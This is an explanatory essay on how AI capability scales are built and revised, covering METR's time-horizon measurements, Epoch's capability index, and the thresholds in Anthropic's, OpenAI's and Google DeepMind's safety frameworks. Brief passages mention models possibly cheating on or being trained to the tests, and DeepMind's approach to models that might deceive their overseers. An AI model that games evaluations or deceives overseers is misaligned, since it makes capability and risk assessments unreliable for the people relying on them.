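Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are in METR's collection. Opus 4.5 had passed four of the five 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 passed the same four 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve improving a measurable result. METR concluded that Opus 4.6's scores were probably genuine and not the result of cheating, and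 that a handful of tasks had moved the horizon by almost 5 hours.

METR was least sure about its task lengths. To check them, it compared the times of people who had finished the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. A model that passes those tasks therefore gets too much credit.

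Capping every task length at 8 hours, a crude test of this, shortened horizons by 10–15%. Some models' horizons still exceeded 8 hours, so the long horizons aren't due only to large overestimates of how long the longest tasks take.

In its other test, METR added random errors to the task lengths, fitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level of error, and measured how much the horizon rose on average. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%. Three other curves gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after the same correction, much closer together than before. All four corrections rely on the same assumption about the errors, which makes their agreement less convincing. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%.

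Most of the alternatives METR tried shortened the 50% horizon, but that doesn't show that 12 hours was too high. The study didn't try counting people's failed attempts, and when ErnestScribbler later did, horizons lengthened. Each change on its own also keeps the estimate within the model's 95% confidence interval, which Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out public tasks and also correcting for errors lowers the estimate to the bottom of that range. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of anything in the analysis.

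### Why the top of the scale is the least certain

A model of moderate ability nearly always passes many of the tasks in a collection and nearly always fails many others. Its 50% point lies between these two groups, and any reasonable curve will put it in about the same place. A model near the top passes most of the long tasks too, so the collection has few tasks beyond its 50% point to help locate it.

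The equation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If *T* is the length of the longest tasks in a collection, and the curve gives a model a success rate of *s* on them, rearranging the equation gives

h = T × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

For a collection whose longest tasks take 8 hours, the horizons would be:

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 h | 8 h |
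| 60% | 12 h | 18 h |
| 70% | 19 h | 44 h |
| 80% | 32 h | 128 h |
| 90% | 72 h | 648 h |

Suppose there are ten of these 8-hour tasks, so that each step down the table means solving one more. With a *β* of 1, going from five solved to six adds 4 hours to the horizon, and going from eight to nine adds 40. The slope makes no difference to the horizon at a success rate of 50%, but at 80% the flatter curve quadruples it. A model's failures on one-minute tasks help determine the slope, so they affect estimates of horizons many hours long.

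METR's collection had some tasks longer than 8 hours but none longer than 30. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a *β* of about 0.6, which would give the model a 56% chance of completing an 8-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one. METR had almost no data to check whether the success rate falls that slowly. This lack of data also explains why the confidence interval is lopsided, with a lower limit a little less than half the estimate and an upper limit more than five times the estimate.

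In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A better model could improve only on the remaining failures, so the collection was of little use for distinguishing a slightly better model from a much better one. Cotra also points out that AI agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. These projects were very well specified, but they are a reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a limit on what a model can do.

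On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR did not change the tasks or the calculation, but the warning still revised the scale by narrowing the range in which METR considered its measurements reliable. A reader relying on a chart saved in April would not have known to trust a later measurement of 20 hours less than one of 10 hours.

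### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR's November 2026 update restored some room at the top. Kinniment and colleagues gave it a title ending in the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". With the new, much longer tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. He reports that the horizon of the leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubled every four months. (Press reports give four months as the finding of the original chart, but METR's 2025 paper found about seven. The shorter figure is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.)

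Most of the human times in the new scale are estimates, a larger share than before. METR could check its earlier estimates only on tasks that people had also completed while being timed, and those were mostly short. Nobody knows whether its estimates for week-long tasks are as good. Even if they are, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

METR's update gives readers more help in judging the results, with robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon. Six weeks earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as task collections grew to include longer tasks. Such plots can show whether the time a task takes humans still predicts its difficulty for AI for tasks near a model's horizon.

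The tasks in the original collection also had to be scorable by software, a weakness that adding longer tasks alone could not fix. AI companies can train models on almost any task with automatic scoring by rewarding the attempts that pass. As METR pointed out in its January note, an evaluator who wants such tasks to reflect real work has to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. Models may therefore improve faster on these tasks than on work that a person has to assess.

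METR added some work of that kind, including a task in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

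These ratings are ordinal, so they have no doubling time. They can show that Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors, but not whether judgment is improving half as fast as coding or a tenth as fast. METR also had only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, called work of this sort "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

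Evidence from AI companies suggests a large gap between METR's original tasks and everyday work. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, automatically scored ones. The writer and investor Ramez Naam then used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal reports that Naam estimated about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

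Some gap is expected, because employees' tasks often depend on background knowledge that METR deliberately excludes from its own tasks. Naam's figures also rely on an adjustment to OpenAI's data and an extrapolation of METR's results, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But errors in METR's curve fitting probably don't explain the gap, because most of the alternatives in its March study lengthened the 80% horizon, which would widen the gap.

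## Comparing results across versions of a scale

After METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, some AI models had two time horizons and others had only an old one. Anyone who wants to draw a trend through such results has to make them comparable first, and there are five main ways to do it.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | tests earlier systems again on the new version | companies may have withdrawn the systems |
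| Bridging tasks | keeps some tasks in both versions and uses them to convert scores | few tasks suit both weak and strong systems, and companies may train on them |
| Joining two series | uses old scores up to some date and new scores after it | a change of scale at the join can look like a change in AI |
| Publishing both versions | keeps two full sets of results | readers may mix them |
| Declaring a break | starts again and warns against comparison | the trend is lost |

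Re-estimation needs the fewest assumptions, because every system in the series takes the same test, but it soon becomes impossible for older systems. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had results under the first version (TH1). Some of the others were no longer available, some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. Before OpenAI withdrew an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, METR had run both on the new tasks with its old software. An evaluator planning a revision can keep many older systems in the series by running them on draft tasks while companies still offer them.

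Bridging tasks have to be easy enough for old systems to pass some and hard enough for new systems to fail some. *The Price of Intelligence* needed a single capability scale for models from two eras. It accepted a benchmark as an anchor only if it linked the eras and still separated recent models, and ten benchmarks qualified. METR's revision left 102 tasks unchanged, but at most 14 of these take people 8 hours or more, so the unchanged tasks would be a weak bridge for the leading models.

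METR also publishes both versions on its results page, which marks 1.1 as current and keeps the 1.0 figures for models released up to November 2025. The version number alone does not identify a result, because METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but left the label at 1.1. A citation therefore needs both the version number and the date.

### What the revision did to METR's trend

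The effect is easiest to see with two models, the GPT-4 of 6 November 2023 (which METR calls GPT-4 1106) and GPT-5. Their release dates are 640 days apart, and the doubling time between them is

640 / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

METR's January 2026 figures give these results:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Growth | 16-fold | 59-fold |
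| Number of doublings | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Doubling time | 159 days | 109 days |

A reader who noted GPT-4's horizon in 2025 and looked up GPT-5's in February 2026 would have combined 8.5 minutes with 214 minutes and calculated a doubling time of 138 days. Combining the newer figure for GPT-4, 3.6 minutes, with the older one for GPT-5, 138 minutes, gives 122 days. Both results fall between the two correct ones, so neither looks wrong.

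The new version widens the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by about 1.9 doublings. GPT-4's lower score accounts for 1.2 of them and GPT-5's higher score for 0.6. About two thirds of the apparent acceleration therefore came from lowering the score of a model that was already more than two years old.

This pair exaggerates the change. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead, the doubling time falls only from 172 days to 151. In METR's fitted trend for all its leading models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, a 21% reduction. Because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, this means progress was 26% faster, although METR described it as 20% more rapid. Over a year, horizons would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

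The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weaker evidence that the two versions agree than it seems. As METR points out, the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share many tasks. METR also fitted the new trend to fewer models. The March correction probably reversed a little of the change. If it cut GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time for that pair would be 115 days instead of 109.

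METR had changed its tasks and its testing software together, so it tested three models on every combination of the two. The 50% horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, the new tasks caused most of the change. For GPT-4o, either the new tasks or the new software alone would have produced most of the fall. METR also tested the new software on the old tasks with two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The software effect had no consistent direction and some of it is probably chance, which fits METR's view that it was small overall. But an evaluator who assumed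 it was zero could be wrong by a third for a single model.

### Why the long trend stayed at 196 days

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every 196 days in both versions. METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined those models' old horizons with the new ones for later models.

The ends of this joined series hardly moved. The early points are identical by construction, and Opus 4.5, the last point, rose by 11%, equal to about one month of growth at the long-run rate in a series of more than six years. GPT-5, released three months earlier, rose by 55%, or about four months of growth. The largest change was to the November 2023 version of GPT-4. That point is near the middle of the series, where moving a point shifts a fitted line up or down without tilting it much. The shape of the series did change, with slower growth before GPT-4 and faster growth after it,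 and METR found that a straight line fitted slightly less well.

Some of that bend may come from joining results from the two versions of the scale. When METR scored two versions of GPT-4 on the new tasks, their horizons fell by 35% and 57%. Weaker models' horizons might have fallen too if METR had been able to test them. A rough calculation from the release dates suggests that halving the three oldest horizons would have shortened the long-run doubling time by about a tenth. The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is therefore poor evidence that the two versions of the scale agree.

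### A new scale reported as news about AI

Some commentators took the January release to mean that AI was improving about twice as fast as METR had thought. They compared the original doubling time of seven months with one of three to four months for recent models. Those two figures come from different versions of the scale and cover different periods.

METR's figures can be used to separate the effect of revising the scale from the effect of measuring only recent models. On the old version, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period and 109 days for models released since 2024. On the new version, the figure since 2024 was 89 days. Going from 196 to 89 makes progress look 2.2 times as fast, but starting in 2024 accounts for a factor of 1.8 and the revision for only 1.2. Fitting a line to the recent models alone on the old version would already have shown most of the apparent speed-up.

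The recent acceleration may well be real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics, though all three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR's own data provide weaker evidence. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, and all four matched the past data about equally well.

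The choice of models can also change a trend even when every score stays the same. In November 2026 METR published a graph of Anthropic's models on an index called AECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph twice, first with only the public models and then with only the largest model family of each period. In the second graph, the data fitted a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. An evaluator who re-estimates only 14 of 33 models makes a similar choice.

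News reports made a different error. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured a doubling in the length of software tasks AI could complete, which does not mean that AI is twice as good under either version of the scale.

### Linking tests through their results

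Schools often need to compare pupils who sat different exams. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical methods that do this by estimating people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. They can also compare AI systems that have never taken the same test, provided that the tests are linked by other systems that took more than one of them.

Suppose that model A scores 80% on an old test and 50% on a new one. In the simplest version of the theory, success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

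p = σ(ability − difficulty), with σ as in METR's equation

Model A has taken both tests, so its results can be used to link them. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one, so the new test cuts the odds by a factor of four. Model B has taken only the new test and scored 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its odds on the old test should be four times higher, at 16 to 1, which gives an expected score of about 94%.

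The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a much larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method as a way to "stitch" benchmarks together, so that a trend can continue after any one of them saturates. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* now puts the number at 41. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

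σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where *C_m* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. *D_b* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α_b* is its slope, which sets how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. METR's equation has the same form, but METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from human working time. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, so it can use almost any benchmark with scores between 0 and 1.

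The slopes differ widely. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models with capabilities near 145, but WeirdML still gives some information about models further away.

Because the unit is arbitrary, Epoch AI fixes the scale with two anchors. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rescales the other scores to match. The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and the 90% interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave a "rough plan" to keep both values as benchmarks were added, but Epoch AI has since said that it may revisit them.

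When Epoch AI adds a benchmark or a model, it fits the whole index again. Old scores can then shift even if nobody has retested the old models, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns. For example, suppose that before scaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 2.0, GPT-5 is at 4.0 and a third model is at 5.0. The third model's ECI is

130 + 20 × (5.0 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 160

A new benchmark then raises the estimate of GPT-5's capability to 4.2. GPT-5 stays at 150 because it is an anchor, but the third model falls to 157.3 though its own results haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and Epoch AI describes the real shifts as slight. In effect, every model is re-estimated whenever the index changes. This keeps the current list consistent, but a score from last year's list shouldn't be used in the same calculation as one from today's.

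The method also assumes that one number can describe each system. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that this assumption fails when people are included in the comparison. Most people score almost perfectly on visual reasoning tests such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't place people both above and below these models, so the index uses four. The same problem would arise if a new kind of AI system had very different strengths from the old ones. The link between the old and new tests would then depend on which systems happened to have taken both.

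Training on the tests can also damage the link. If a company trains its models for a benchmark that serves as a bridge, the benchmark becomes easier for those models only, and the index overstates their general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness. It runs some evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which reduces the related problem of companies reporting only their best scores.

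A conversion between two scales depends on the version of each. When ECI was launched in 2025, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, and only TH1 existed. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 4.0 doublings apart on TH1 and 5.9 apart on the next version, TH1.1. If the 5-point rule had held exactly for those two models, one doubling on TH1.1 would correspond to only 3.4 points. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons converted from ECI, so the gaps it reports may partly come from the conversion.

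### Indices that replace their parts

The testing company Artificial Analysis averages scores on a set of benchmarks to produce its Intelligence Index. When it replaces some of the benchmarks, it issues a new version of its method. Replacing benchmarks keeps the index useful for comparing current models, but it can change the average by itself.

Here is an invented example with three benchmarks. The makers replace an easy one, on which both models do well, with a hard one:

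| | Benchmark 1, replaced | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | New benchmark | Old average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 85 | 80 | 72 | 45 | 79 | 66 |

Both models seem to have got much worse, and model B has overtaken model A. The change of order may reflect a real difference between the models, because the new benchmark separates them better, but both averages fell because the new benchmark is harder. An item response model would have estimated that difficulty and allowed for it, whereas averaging counts 30% on a hard test as worse than 90% on an easy one.

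Outside researchers can repair the series if they have the results for each benchmark. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats every benchmark in every version of the method as a separate test and links them all with an item response model. It also counts a benchmark as a new test once more than half of the models scored on two successive dates have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. This rule works even if nobody announces a revision, so it can detect corrections like the one METR made in March under an unchanged label.

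Another precaution is to repeat an analysis with a different index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, uses ECI to measure how far the models in those papers fall behind the best ones. When it substituted the Artificial Analysis index, its two main results kept the same direction, but that index covered only 55% of the 18,574 papers.

### A revision that kept old ratings

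The makers of a scale can choose its new boundaries so that old ratings stay valid. In February 2007, for example, the US National Weather Service replaced the Fujita scale for tornadoes with the Enhanced Fujita scale. Both run from 0 to 5, and surveyors assign a rating by inspecting the damage. Engineers had found that the wind speeds for the upper levels were too high, because slower winds could destroy a well-built house.

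For the Enhanced Fujita (EF) tornado scale, the designers had experts estimate the wind speeds that would cause various kinds of damage, and had others rate the same damage on the original Fujita (F) scale. They fitted a line relating the two sets of judgements and used it to move the wind-speed boundaries between levels. The top level now starts just above 200 miles per hour instead of at 261, but damage that would have earned an F5 was meant to earn an EF5. Tornado records going back to 1950 could therefore keep their level numbers, but not the wind speeds attached to them.

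People may apply two versions of a scale differently even when the boundaries between levels match. The United States averaged nearly one top-level tornado a year until mid-2013, then had none until June 2025. Such a long gap suggests that surveyors became stricter under the new scale, although chance could explain part of it.

The makers of an AI ladder could use the same approach by storing the outputs of the systems they rate, having assessors rate a sample under both the old and new descriptions, and setting the new boundaries where the ratings match. However, this would also preserve any mistakes in the old boundaries. If the old Level 3 was much too easy, it would be better to move it and re-estimate.

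### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Linking makes scores comparable, but it doesn't make a step near the bottom of a scale equal to one near the top. On METR's chart, every tenfold increase in the time horizon takes up the same height, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They tested the curve behind this finding by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy, and much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to pass a task of any given length.

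Both versions of METR's scale put GPT-4 in the flat part of the curve, between 2 and 30 minutes. A small change in its results can therefore produce a large change in its horizon, so the fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may reflect very little difference in ability. Yet that fall accounts for two thirds of the extra doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The steeper trend since 2023 depends heavily on models in this range, where a difference in minutes is the least reliable sign of a difference in ability.

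This criticism weakens the individual horizons more than the long-run trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each system an ability score, calculated without reference to minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores nearly coincided with METR's points (R² = 0.996), matching them more closely than their own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability at its software tasks while calling it a time horizon. This would make the chart a sound record of progress but a poor guide to which tasks a particular model can do. The chart may not remain a sound record, because difficulty won't necessarily keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours.

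Equal differences in ability scores may not represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on ECI should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis replies in *General capability* (2026) that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the 15 points from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as those from 115 to 130. Equal steps do have an exact meaning within Epoch AI's formula, where five more points multiply a model's odds of success on WeirdML by about 1.5, whatever its starting level. But someone could stretch the upper half of the scale and adjust the formula to predict exactly the same benchmark scores, so the data alone can't show which version has the equal steps. Lewis concludes that benchmarks may show which model is better but not by how much, in which case they can't settle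 whether progress is speeding up.

A scale can also give the right doubling time even if every horizon on it is wrong. ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times typically differ from one another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times barely changed because the ratios between horizons stayed about the same. For example, if GPT-4's 8.5 minutes and GPT-5's 138 minutes are both 2.3 times too short, the corrected horizons are about 20 and 317 minutes, and the second is still 16 times the first.

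Time Horizon 1.1 changed the trend because it lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. An error in the human times could also change the trend if it grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which he couldn't test. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the latest models' horizons would be too short as well. If correcting this raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 200 and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between them would fall from 159 days to 140. He has asked METR for the data needed to settle the question.

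## Revising a scale that carries duties

A company that ties precautions to a capability threshold has a stake in where the threshold lies. Suppose its policy requires stronger security for any model that scores 70 on a biology test, and its new model scores 72. The company can spend several months on security, or decide that 70 was too low and raise the threshold to 75. Raising it may be justified, because the people who chose 70 may have had little idea what such a score meant. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or trying to save time and money.

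A contract can create the opposite incentive. If reaching AGI would free a company from payments to a partner, the company gains from a definition that is easy to meet.

A company can also keep the threshold and change what has to happen when a model reaches it. None of the five parts of a scale's operationalization covers this, so readers who compare only the descriptions of capability will miss the change. Anthropic's most important revision so far was a change of this kind.

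### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's September 2023 policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

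Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was still current in early December. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's other announcements give reasons for the main changes:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt without human help now leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards. AI research gets its own threshold. | The original level of autonomy didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. AI that advances AI research could outpace safety testing. |
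| 2.1, March 2025 | The AI research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress. Help for state weapons programmes becomes a threshold. | It was unclear which capabilities needed more than ASL-3. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier to come from users who get round its safeguards. |
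| 3.0, February 2026 | The company's own plans become separate from its recommendations for the whole industry. | The thresholds were ambiguous, and one company might be unable to meet the higher duties alone. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" now clearly means doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. | Readers could take the old wording either way. |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has new wording. | The new wording fits the threat better. |
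| 3.4, July 2026 | Help from AI doesn't count as dramatic acceleration if overall progress is steady or slowing. | Steady progress may simply continue without speeding up. |

The meaning of "ASL" also changed twice. In 2023 the term could describe either a model or a set of safeguards, but Version 2.0 restricted it to safeguards. Version 3.0 restricted it further, to the safeguards Anthropic maintains for existing models, because the company had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

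A model's ASL is therefore a poor record of its capability. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it has sometimes applied safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

The explanation gives biology as an example. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available before they finish.

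Version 3.0 weakened the duty attached to the thresholds. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 sets out measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and stricter ones that it recommends to every developer but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It also points out that some safeguards may be beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

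The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at AI that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a well-funded team must be able to use the AI for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. A model could therefore meet either version of the threshold without meeting the other.

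### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its beta Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored models both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if every score was high or lower.

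Version 2, from April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI must safeguard a High model but may release it if it judges the safeguards sufficient, whereas the beta required it to withhold any model with a final score of high. A reader who remembered only the beta might have concluded that OpenAI broke its own rules when it released a High model to the public in 2025.

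Version 2 also changed the areas OpenAI tracks, which are now biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As Presgraves observes, OpenAI now treats long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as subjects for research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and planned to deal with it through rules on how people use its products, such as a ban on political campaigning. It planned to keep the framework for severe risks that it could measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI has to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

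Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark capabilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The February 2025 version dropped autonomy as a separate area, recommended a degree of security for each level, and added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. The third version, in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

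DeepMind adopted a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion. Both companies had access to much the same published research, so the evidence didn't determine either choice, and each company had to judge which risks belonged in its policy.

Policies also differ in which risks they set thresholds for. Anthropic's has none for cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to exclude cyber risks from the core threats, even if they are less catastrophic on their own. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills Critical, but those skills alone would not bring a model to any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

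### One threshold under two versions

Ratings on Anthropic's AI research threshold look like a series, but the question changed along the way:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Policy version | Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | Can it fully automate entry-level AI research? | No |
| August | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 3.4 | Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress? | No, the speed-up is less than twofold |
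| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.4 | Has this model met the threshold? | No, but this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's overall progress | 3.4 | Does Anthropic observe or expect a doubling? | Yes, because of expected future models |

Version 3.0 put the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In version 3.4 there are two ways to reach it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to double in pace, compared with both of these rates:

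- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI
- the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models

AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. A year at double speed then gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

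Part of Opus 4.6's February rating carries over to the new version. A model that can't fully automate entry-level research can't replace every scientist at Anthropic either. But it might still double the pace of progress by helping people with many tasks, so the rating doesn't settle that part of the threshold. A positive rating would have carried over even less well, because automating junior work doesn't guarantee a doubling.

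The change of baseline matters as well. Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 10 points a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and by 14 a year in the fastest sustained period without much help from AI. It now rises by 24 points in a year, mainly because of AI. That is more than double the 2018–2024 average, so it would reach the version 3.0 threshold. Version 3.4 requires at least 28 points. If Anthropic expected AI to bring a rise of 30 points the next year, however, it could declare the threshold met already, since expected doublings now count. (These figures are invented.)

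According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR used Anthropic's private report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. This is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so the rating depended on judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

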